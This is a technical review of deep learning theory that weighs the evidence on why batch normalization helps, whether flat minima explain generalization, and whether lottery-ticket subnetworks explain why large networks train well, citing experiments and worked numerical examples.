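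The theorem compares two networks at the same weights, not at different points in training, so this rise does not contradict it. A VGG network without normalization also became much sharper. But smoothness is usually thought to speed up training because a sharp landscape rules out a high learning rate η, and the result undermines that reasoning. Cohen and colleagues found the plateau of sharpness at 2/η, which they named the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a small language model. They also found that resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, as standard theory recommends, was slower than keeping it at its initial value, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

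In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues explain how their results fit with those of Santurkar and colleagues, who had measured "effective smoothness". This is the largest change in the gradient, per unit of distance, along the direction of the next step, so lower values mean a smoother path. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with and without batch normalization at the same learning rates on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both, the measure jumped to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there, although the normalized network trained faster every time. They point out that Santurkar and colleagues' VGG results show the same pattern. At a learning rate of 0.1, the values for both VGG networks hover around 20, which is 2/0.1, and the normalized network's curve is steadier but not lower.

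Santurkar and colleagues had found a large difference in smoothness between deep linear networks with and without batch normalization, but they had measured it over 30 times the length of a training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement over the length of an actual step, the difference disappeared. It returned when they measured over 30 times that length, where the value for the normalized network stayed at 2/η and the other network was much less smooth.

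Both sets of measurements can therefore be correct. Normalization does not seem to make the landscape smoother over the distance that training covers in one step, but it may make it smoother further away. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this could explain why normalized networks tolerate higher learning rates. It would not explain why they also train faster at the same learning rate. These comparisons used gradient descent on all the data at once. With small random batches, sharpness need not settle at any particular value, so smoothness may be a better explanation in that setting.

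Newer theory still does not fully explain how batch normalization works. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that normalization can reduce the steepest possible slope of the loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalization layers, and gives an example in which the factor is about 10²⁵. This result concerns the steepest points in the loss landscape, which training may never come near. *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) still describes a full theory of batch normalization's stabilizing effect as an open question.

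### Direction, length and scale

Kohler and colleagues' own explanation starts from a property that Ioffe and Szegedy had already noted. Doubling all the weights leading into a normalized unit doubles both the unit's values and their standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, and the learned scale γ takes over the role of its length. Gradient descent can then search for the right direction and length separately.

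Kohler and colleagues proved that separating the length of the weights from their direction helps in a simple case, a classifier with one unit and normally distributed data. All the points where the gradient is zero then lie on a single line through the origin, whatever the loss function. Normalized gradient descent converges to that line at an exponential rate, so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. The known guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on this problem is much slower. For ordinary linear regression, however, the two methods have convergence guarantees of the same order, so the separation does not always help. The proofs also assume a special choice of step size and use averages over the whole population instead of a batch. There is also some practical evidence that the separation helps. Kohler and colleagues cite experiments in which weight normalization,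 which separates length from direction without using the activations, speeds up training much as batch normalization does.

The same property stabilizes training in another way. Doubling the weights into a normalized unit halves their gradient. Each step is half as long and the weights are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. If a high learning rate makes the weights grow, later steps have less effect. This may be why the normalized Inception could use learning rates at which the original overflowed. Ioffe and Szegedy described the effect in 2015, but as an additional benefit rather than the main explanation.

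Normalization also controls the size of the signals passing through a deep network. In a residual network, each block computes a correction and adds it to its own input. If the correction has the same variance as the input and is unrelated to it, each block doubles the variance, and ten blocks multiply it by 1,024. If normalization instead gives every correction a variance of one, a signal that starts with a variance of one reaches a variance of only 11 after ten blocks. Each new correction is also small compared with the signal it joins, so at the start of training every block changes its input only slightly. According to *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021), earlier research showed that this keeps gradients well behaved and makes it possible to train networks with thousands of layers.

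*Batch Normalization Decomposed* (Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) indirectly supports this explanation while testing a different one. Earlier work had suggested that normalization helps by keeping a network's representations of different examples from becoming too alike before training starts. Nachum and colleagues took the unnormalized network from that work and changed only the scale of its random initial weights, which had been too small. The representations were still too alike by the earlier standard, but the network now reached high training accuracy. In this network, a suitable initial scale provided the benefit that others had credited to normalization.

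These explanations are compatible with one another and with part of the smoothness account, since reasonably sized signals tend to produce reasonably sized gradients. Batch normalization changes several things at once, and its benefits may have several causes.

### Networks without normalization

If normalization has several effects, engineers should be able to remove it and replace the effects one at a time. Brock and colleagues did this with a family of residual networks called NFNets. To control the signal's size, they divided each block's input by its predicted standard deviation and multiplied the correction the block adds by a small constant, such as 0.2. They standardized the weights to stop the average activation from drifting away from zero in deeper layers. They added dropout and similar methods to make up for the random variation between batches, which helps normalized networks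 generalize. These changes were enough at moderate batch sizes, but training with large batches was unstable until they limited each unit's gradient in proportion to the size of its weights.

The largest NFNet reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for networks trained without extra data. A smaller one matched the accuracy of a leading normalized network while training up to 8.7 times faster. Batch normalization is therefore not necessary to train very accurate image classifiers. The result also supports the view that batch normalization helps in several ways, because Brock and colleagues had to replace several of its effects to match its performance. It doesn't prove that batch normalization works the same way as its replacements, since different methods can solve the same problem. It also doesn't directly test the internal covariate shift explanation, because the experiments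 didn't separately vary how stable the distributions of layer inputs were.

Most language models use Transformers, a type of network that usually has layer normalization. This computes the mean and variance across the units for each piece of input, so examples in a batch do not affect one another. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that the outputs of trained layer normalization, plotted against its inputs, often form an S-shaped curve. They replaced the layers with a function that they called Dynamic Tanh:

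y = γ tanh(αx) + β

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and α is a learned number. The function treats each activation separately and never computes a mean or a variance. An image classifier scored 82.5% on ImageNet with this function and 82.3% with layer normalization. Language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters also did about as well with it as with their usual normalization.

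When Zhu and colleagues kept α but removed tanh, training collapsed, so squashing extreme values was essential. They also found that α closely followed 1 divided by the standard deviation of the activations throughout training. The network had learned to approximate the rescaling that normalization performs, which suggests that controlling scale matters even when the scale isn't calculated explicitly.

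Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for better functions of this kind and chose a similar S-shaped curve, which they named Derf. It raised the same classifier's accuracy to 82.8%, and it matched or beat layer normalization on images, speech, DNA and text. But in all ten models they compared, the version with normalization fitted the training data better than the version with Derf. Derf's advantage was in generalization, while internal covariate shift and smoothness were both proposed to explain why normalization speeds up training. Derf's higher accuracy does not show that it also provides that speedup.

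Chen and colleagues still appeal to the old explanation once, when they suggest that outputs centred on zero could reduce internal covariate shift. They added a constant to the outputs and found that accuracy fell as the constant grew, and that training failed when it reached 2. But a constant offset does not change during training, so it is not a shift in Ioffe and Szegedy's sense. The experiment shows that centring matters, but it does not test whether keeping the distribution of outputs stable during training matters too.

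In another, more informative test, Chen and colleagues replaced normalization with a plain linear function, and training failed. When they cut the same function off at −1 and 1, the classifier reached 82.2% accuracy, almost the same as with layer normalization. Keeping activations within bounds may therefore provide most of the benefit of normalization in Transformers. This is less certain for batch normalization, because Dynamic Tanh did not replace it well in residual image networks in Zhu and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

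## Do flat minima explain generalization?

Santurkar and colleagues used the shape of the loss landscape to explain why normalized networks train quickly. An older hypothesis is that networks generalize, or predict well on new data, because training settles in wide, flat regions of that landscape rather than in narrow valleys. Among similar networks trained in similar ways, the flatter ones often do generalize better. But the usual measures of flatness can change a great deal while the network's outputs stay the same, and in many modern networks they do not predict generalization. Researchers have also trained very flat networks that mostly memorized their training data.

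### The description-length argument

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that flat minima generalize better. They described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the reasoning. In a flat region, the weights can be rounded coarsely without raising the loss much, so it takes fewer bits to describe the network. According to the minimum description length principle, models with shorter descriptions generalize better. The description-length bounds that Wilson uses to defend classical theory support this link between description length and generalization.

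The one-weight model with loss ½aw² shows how many bits flatness can save. Suppose the weight lies between −1 and 1, and a rise in loss of 0.01 is acceptable. If a = 2, the weight can be off by 0.1, so ten intervals cover the range and specifying one takes about 3.3 bits. If a = 200, the weight can be off by only 0.01, so it takes 100 intervals and about 6.6 bits. For a network with a million such weights, the flatter minimum would save about 3.3 million bits.

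*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes a more common argument, which treats the loss on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the shift is 0.1, the trained weight's loss on new data is 0.01 when a = 2 and 1 when a = 200. This argument is weaker because the two surfaces may differ by more than a simple shift, and any shift may be smaller in steep directions than in gentle ones.

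### Large batches and sharp minima

The hypothesis became prominent when Keskar and colleagues used it to explain a practical problem. Engineers wanted to train with large batches, because many processors can share each step, but the resulting networks tended to do worse on new data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images and speech, five times each, with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10% of the training data. Both methods fitted the training data about equally well, but large batches lowered each network's average test accuracy, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

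To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around the trained weights:

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

Each weight wᵢ could move by at most 0.001 × (|wᵢ| + 1). By this measure, the large-batch solutions were about 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, switching from small to large batches raised sharpness from 8.7 to 925 and lowered test accuracy from 89.2% to 87.3%.

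Keskar and colleagues attributed the difference to the noise in gradients estimated from only a few examples. This noise can shake the weights out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one. With large batches there is too little noise, so training stays in whatever valley it enters first. This account fits poorly with their own finding that data augmentation and some other remedies recovered part of the lost accuracy even though the solutions remained relatively sharp.

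Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, traced the accuracy lost in large-batch training to its smaller number of updates. Researchers usually train for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training data. With 50,000 images, a batch size of 256 gives about 195 updates per epoch and a batch size of 5,000 gives 10. Hoffer and colleagues found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so large-batch training ended closer to where it began. When they gave large-batch training as many updates as small-batch training and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, the gap in accuracy disappeared. Without the extra updates, a higher learning rate and a change to batch normalization reduced the gap from about 5 points to between 1 and 2.

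Hoffer and colleagues found that training longer at a high learning rate improved the final network, even after its error on held-out data had levelled off. The improvement appeared only after they lowered the rate. Keskar and colleagues could therefore have trained too little, even though they continued until the loss stopped improving.

Hoffer and colleagues' result refutes the idea that large batches inevitably harm generalization, but not the flat-minima hypothesis. They themselves suggested that training might need many updates to reach wide minima. The result still weakens the evidence for that hypothesis, because too few updates could cause both sharpness and poor generalization without either causing the other.

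### The reparametrization objection

A more basic problem is that sharpness depends on how a network's weights represent its function. Take a network with one hidden ReLU unit, an incoming weight a > 0 and an outgoing weight b. For positive inputs its output is abx. If the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, the squared loss is:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every point where ab = 1 is a minimum, and the network computes the same function at all of them. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same prediction for every input and generalize equally well. At a minimum, the second derivatives are b² for a and a² for b, and the mixed derivative is 1. The Hessian's eigenvalues are then 0, along the curve ab = 1, and a² + b². Because one eigenvalue is zero, the trace equals λ_max, the usual measure of sharpness. Both are 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

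In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition has the opposite problem, since it makes every minimum infinitely flat. In the example, the loss stays below 0.005 wherever ab is within 0.1 of 1. This region is a strip of width 0.2/a, which narrows as a grows but never ends. Its area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. All the minima lie in this infinite region, so its size cannot distinguish between them.

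The example is less of a problem for the description-length argument. At (1, 1), either weight alone can be off by 0.1 before the loss reaches 0.005. At (10, 0.1), a can be off by 1 but b by only 0.01. The bits saved on a equal the extra bits needed for b, so the total is the same, even though λ_max is fifty times as large. The two do not always cancel exactly, because rescaling changes volumes when two layers have different numbers of weights. Dinh and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a related mismatch, which is that reparametrizing the weights changes flatness but not the Kullback–Leibler divergence that appears in the Bayesian arguments for flatness.

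Raw sharpness might still be informative about the networks that training finds, but this depends on the training method. A defender could argue that real training doesn't produce weights like (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent would not stay there, because the sharpness exceeds 2/0.1 = 20. However, Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, considered networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of their weights, as normalization layers can ensure. They proved that training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay computes the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay. The weights become far larger in the second case. Doubling all the weights of such a network divides its curvature by four, so two training runs that make identical predictions throughout can end with very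 different sharpness.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues proposed a repair in 2021, called adaptive sharpness. It measures how much the loss can rise when each weight moves in proportion to its own size:

adaptive sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all changes δ with ‖δ/w‖ ≤ ρ

Here δ/w is each change divided by the corresponding weight, and ρ sets the size of the search region. Rescaling the weights rescales the permitted changes by the same factors, so the result stays the same. For very small random changes, the average rise in loss is proportional to a sum over the weights, where each term is the weight squared times the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In the example, this sum is a²b² + b²a², which equals 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

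Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a network's outputs. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the network's probability for the correct label. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up its outputs makes it more confident, which reduces both the loss and the sharpness without changing the labels it chooses. Suppose a classifier has two classes and one weight w, and gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The adaptive curvature, w²p(1 − p), is 0.42 when w = 2 and 0.0045 when w = 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing each network's outputs by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of scale.

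### Large comparisons of measures

The best evidence for flatness comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared many complexity measures. Their main set of 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks covered every combination of three settings for seven hyperparameters, and they trained all the networks to about the same loss so that differences in fit would not distort the results. The best measure was a sharpness measure, based on how far the weights could move in the worst direction, in proportion to their sizes, before training error exceeded 10%. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the networks by generalization gap, it scored 0.48 across all the networks and 0.52 on a stricter test, which averages comparisons between networks that differ in one hyperparameter. This is about as good as ranking the networks by their true generalization gaps with random errors of about two percentage points added,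 which scored 0.49 on the stricter test.

The average hid large differences, however. The measure scored 0.82 for changes in depth and 0.76 for learning rate, but only 0.15 for dropout. Another sharpness measure, which did not adjust for the size of each weight, scored −0.36 there, so it tended to rank networks with different dropout rates in the wrong order.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks and found similarly uneven results. One flatness measure did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip, even on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that did. One likely reason is that most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout and these did not, so a measure that does well on one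 collection of networks may not do well on another. The paper's worst-case test is severe, since a property could influence generalization without always determining it. But an explanation of why deep networks generalize should at least hold for ordinary changes in depth.

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness works for the larger networks that people now use. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. They found no support for either in three collections of Transformers:

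- For 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. A negative correlation means that flatter networks tended to do worse.
- The next collection came from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and consisted of 72 versions, nearly all of them trained further on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best ones, and flatter versions did consistently worse on unusual images such as sketches.
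- For 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

Some of these networks were not trained to near-zero error, and sharpness measured away from a minimum partly reflects the slope of the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalized better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the sharpness measure. For the Transformers, one version gave a correlation of −0.68.

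The learning rate probably explains part of this pattern. Higher learning rates led to flatter networks, much as the plateau at 2/η would suggest. A high learning rate often improves generalization in a ResNet trained from scratch, but when fine-tuning a model such as CLIP, it can overwrite useful features learned from a much larger data set. Flatness may therefore appear helpful or harmful depending on what the learning rate does.

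Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that no single measure of sharpness can suit all data. They studied a model like the two-weight example but with many pairs of weights, where each coefficient is a product βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Suppose the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both fit the training data. The first solution is flatter by the average-case measure (1 versus 2), but the second is flatter by the worst-case measure (0.5 versus 1). The average-case measure predicts generalization better if the true rule uses only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure does if the rule uses them all about equally. Choosing a measure therefore requires knowledge of the data, which flatness was supposed to make unnecessary.

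Zhang and Louis looked for measures that change when a network's performance does not. They trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 barely affected test error, but it raised the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network, from around 0.1 to more than 100,000. They tested flatness using PAC-Bayes measures, which depend on how much random disturbance the weights can tolerate. One of the best regarded of these was more stable, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors on these data sets clearly differed.

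### Sharpness-aware minimization

Correlations cannot settle whether flatness causes generalization, so researchers have also tried to make networks flatter. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding the worst point exactly would be too slow, so SAM takes a step of length ρ uphill, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights:

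w′ = w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

new w = w − η∇L(w′)

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) requires two gradient calculations per update instead of one. It typically improves accuracy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it seems especially useful for vision Transformers.

This success is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because SAM does more than reduce curvature. For small ρ, the worst nearby loss is approximately L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so SAM mainly penalizes steep slopes until training gets close to a minimum. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) reviews other complications. In the model with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, SAM favours solutions whose coefficients have a small total size, which could improve generalization for reasons unrelated to flatness. SAM can also reduce λ_max without improving generalization. *Sharpness minimization algorithms do not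 only minimize sharpness to achieve better generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) concludes that low sharpness is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

### Grokking as a test

Grokking allows a clearer test, because the network generalizes long after it has memorized the training data. A standard task is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 97. If flatness causes generalization, making a memorizing network flatter should lead it to generalize.

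Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that generalization requires flatness. They used relative flatness, a measure computed for a single layer that accounts for the size of its weights. Lower values mean a flatter solution. When they trained a network on modular addition, the measure stayed high while the network memorized and fell sharply around the time it began to generalize. They then trained image classifiers with a penalty that pushed them towards sharp solutions. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed at about 60%, compared with 78% for the best ordinary training. When they removed the penalty after 200 epochs, accuracy recovered, and the measure fell from about 2,210 to 1.9 by the end of training.

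The experiment by Han and colleagues shows that penalizing flatness harms generalization, but not that flatness is necessary. On a version of ImageNet with 100 categories, a network kept sharp throughout training still reached 38% accuracy, compared with 43% for ordinary training and 1% for guessing. Relative flatness also depends on confidence, so a network can raise the measure, and count as sharper, by making less confident predictions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty therefore conflicts with the cross-entropy loss. Their abstract describes flatness as "potentially necessary", which is more cautious than their title. They do not hold that flatness is sufficient, since in their account a network's features must also be representative of the data.

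Harwani tested whether flatness is sufficient by training small Transformers on modular addition with SAM, with weight decay, with both and with neither. These are averages for a one-layer network adding numbers modulo 97, with the value of ρ that gave the flattest networks for SAM alone and the one that gave the fastest generalization for SAM with weight decay:

| Training | Final sharpness (λ_max) | Validation accuracy | Epochs until generalization |
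|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0017 | 26% | Never |
| SAM alone | 0.00001 | 34% | Never |
| Weight decay alone | 0.16 | 99.9% | 11,169 |
| SAM and weight decay | 0.73 | 100% | 2,798 |

Across all the set-ups, none of the 180 runs with SAM alone transitioned to generalization, although they produced by far the flattest networks. With weight decay, 99% of 200 runs did. Flatness, as measured by λ_max, is therefore not sufficient for generalization. However, λ_max, like relative flatness, falls as a network becomes more confident, so some of the memorizing networks' flatness may be due to confidence.

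The results also count against the claim that flatness is necessary for generalization. On Han and colleagues' own measure, the networks in the table trained with SAM and weight decay averaged 741, while those trained with neither averaged 27. The networks that generalized were less flat than the ones that memorized, so no threshold of flatness separates the two groups.

Harwani also found that SAM sped up grokking by up to four times when combined with weight decay. Each SAM update needs two gradients, so the saving in computation is closer to a factor of two, and in two-layer networks the best speedups, of 1.6 and 2.0 times, would save almost nothing. It is also unclear whether flatness causes the speedup. In the table, the networks that generalized fastest ended up sharper than those trained with weight decay alone, though their sharpness may have been different during the transition.

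Harwani illustrates the difference between flatness and weight size with a two-layer ReLU network. The inputs are strings of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. A memorizing solution has one hidden unit for each training example, responding only to that example. A generalizing solution can have just four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. With d = 20, 100 training examples and the simplest scale for the weights, the Hessian's trace, which measures flatness, is 22 for both solutions. But the sum of the squared weights is 38,200 for the memorizing solution and 16 for the generalizing one. Weight decay therefore favours the generalizing solution, even though both are equally flat by this measure.

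Measured by the largest eigenvalue, the memorizing solution is even flatter than the generalizing one. Its trace is divided equally among 100 eigenvalues of 0.22, whereas the generalizing solution's largest eigenvalue is at least 1. This also leaves a gap in Harwani's explanation of the speedup. Harwani proved that, once the weights are small enough, SAM can leave a memorizing solution at which gradient descent would stay. But by the same calculation, SAM would also leave a generalizing solution with the same weight scale. The proof may explain why SAM leaves the memorizing solution sooner, but not why it then settles on one that generalizes.

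### The versions that survive

The version of the hypothesis with the best experimental support is that, among convolutional networks with the same architecture, training data and augmentation, those with lower adaptive sharpness often generalize better. This correlation can help researchers compare training runs, but differences in learning rate may account for much of it.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument also still holds in the form of PAC-Bayes bounds. These depend on the size of a region of good weights relative to a prior distribution, while λ_max measures curvature in one direction at one point, so a network can have a very small λ_max and still have no useful bound on its generalization error.

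A third version considers the whole weight space instead of the region around one trained network. Zhang and Louis calculated a bound from the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function that fits the training data. Rescaling a trained network's weights cannot affect this probability. The bound correctly ranked the digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 data sets by difficulty, and it fell with test error as the training set grew. This fits Wilson's suggestion that compressible solutions take up more of the weight space in larger networks. But the bound is the same for every batch size and learning rate, so it cannot explain why some training methods lead to better generalization than others, which Keskar and colleagues had wanted flatness to explain.

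## Do large networks train well because they contain winning lottery tickets?

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found that small image classifiers contain much smaller subnetworks that train just as well alone, as long as they start from their original random weights. The paper suggested that large networks are easy to train because they are likely to contain such a subnetwork. In larger networks, however, researchers have mostly found these subnetworks only after some training. Nobody has shown that they are the reason large networks train well, or found a way to identify them in advance using little compute.

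### Three separate claims

Engineers have known since the 1980s that they can prune a trained network by removing many of its weights, often more than 90%, without making it less accurate. Training the small network from the start would save a lot of computation. But when engineers gave a heavily pruned network new random weights and trained it, it usually ended up less accurate than the original.

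Frankle and Carbin thought the new weights were the problem. They defined a winning ticket as a sparse subnetwork that, trained alone from its original initial weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They hypothesized that an ordinary network with random weights contains a winning ticket far smaller than itself.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a subnetwork with good initial weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They described this conjecture as untested. The number of candidates does grow quickly with size. A layer of 10 units contains 252 different groups of five, while a layer of 20 contains 15,504. Frankle and Carbin hoped that researchers could learn to find winning tickets early and so train networks with less computation.

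Some of these claims could be true and others false. A network might contain a winning ticket but train well for another reason, and it might be impossible to find the ticket without first training the whole network.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin searched for winning tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
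2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are now closest to zero.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved values and return to step 2.

Suppose training shrinks one weight from 0.8 to 0.02 and raises another from 0.1 to 0.9. The procedure removes the first weight and resets the second to 0.1. Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so about 11% (0.8¹⁰) are left after ten rounds. For the network that Frankle and Carbin trained on MNIST, this is roughly 29,000 of 266,000 weights. Finding them takes ten complete training runs, and testing them takes one more.

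On MNIST, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss in 38% fewer steps than the full network. Accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights, about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, and didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% of the weights remained. The gains were larger for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Their winning tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

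To find out whether the initial weights mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each winning ticket's connections but drew new random weights for them. With 21% of the weights left, these MNIST networks took 2.5 times as long as the winning tickets to reach their lowest validation loss and were half a percentage point less accurate. The connections were the same, so the difference must come from the initial weights. The winning tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started close to their final values.

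### Fresh weights and the learning rate

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found that subnetworks often train just as well from fresh random weights as from their original initial weights. They traced the disagreement with the lottery ticket result to the learning rate. In one test they removed 95% of the convolutional weights of VGG-16 and trained the remaining subnetwork on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, it reached 92.6% accuracy with its original initial weights and 91.8% with fresh ones. At 0.1, the usual rate for such networks, it reached 93.2% and 93.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Fresh weights at the usual rate therefore did better than the supposed winning ticket at the low rate.

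Frankle and Carbin had also noticed this sensitivity. In their two deepest networks, they found no winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1. They found some with warmup, which starts with a very low learning rate and raises it gradually, though for one network they also had to lower the peak rate.

The amount of pruning also matters. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of starting weights in VGG-19, a slightly deeper network, trained with warmup. The pruned network matched the full network's accuracy with up to about 80% of its weights removed when it started from fresh weights, and up to about 99% when it started from the original ones. Mild pruning therefore leaves enough spare weights for almost any start to work. This explains part of the disagreement, but not Liu and colleagues' result at 95%, where the original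 weights still gave no clear advantage at the usual learning rate.

### Larger networks and rewinding

The hypothesis had more trouble with the networks that engineers actually used. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the original experiment on several of them. The table gives test accuracies after heavy pruning:

| Network and data | Full network | Pruned, original initial weights | Same connections, fresh weights | Randomly pruned |
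|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, low learning rate | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, usual learning rate | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |

The last two rows show no winning tickets. The pruned networks scored 2.4 to 3.2 points below the full ones, and starting from their original initial weights gave them little or no advantage over starting from new random ones.

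Frankle and colleagues repaired the method with a small change called rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values at an early training step instead of their values before training. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, they rewound ResNet-50 to epoch 6 of 90 and removed 80% of its weights, and the remaining subnetwork matched the full network's accuracy on ImageNet. Rewinding did not reduce the compute needed for training, because they still had to train the full network to identify which weights to keep.

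They also found that, at these levels of pruning, subnetworks found by iterative magnitude pruning matched the full network only when they were stable. To test stability, they trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same weights, with the training examples in different random orders, and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They called the subnetwork stable if the error did not rise along the line. Low learning rates and warmup made subnetworks stable from the start. In the larger networks, subnetworks became stable at about the rewinding step from which pruning began to work, which for ResNet-50 was after about 5% of training. Stability is not enough by itself, since randomly pruned LeNets were nearly stable but still less accurate than the full network.

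Frankle and colleagues stopped using the term "winning ticket" for rewound subnetworks because these subnetworks no longer start from random weights. Frankle's MIT thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, makes the narrower claim that typical image networks contain such subnetworks "from an early point in training".

Winning tickets therefore exist in small networks and in some deeper ones trained with adjusted learning rates. Their existence in standard large networks is unproven, but also very hard to refute, because a network has far too many subnetworks to test and iterative magnitude pruning could be missing the good ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar write that the evidence strongly indicates that the hypothesis holds broadly, but for ImageNet networks the pruning experiments support only the version with rewinding.

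### Signs and masks

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that, in small networks, a winning ticket's success depended on the signs of its initial weights, not their exact sizes. When the researchers set every surviving weight in a layer to the same magnitude but kept its original sign, the networks trained about as well as the winning tickets. The networks did worse when the researchers drew new values without preserving the signs.

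Later work suggests that in harder cases the weights get their useful signs from training. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a finding by Gadhikar and Burkholz that iterative magnitude pruning can fail because resetting the weights erases the signs they learned, and the pruned network has too little capacity to learn good ones again. If so, the initial signs in those networks were not good enough, and training the full network corrected them.

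Zhou and colleagues also studied the mask, the list of ones and zeros that records which weights to keep. Pruning normally fixes the removed weights at zero. When they fixed these weights at their initial values instead, the networks usually did significantly worse. This is probably because the procedure removes weights that finish near zero, and many of these were moving towards zero during training. Setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction, so applying the mask partly trains the network.

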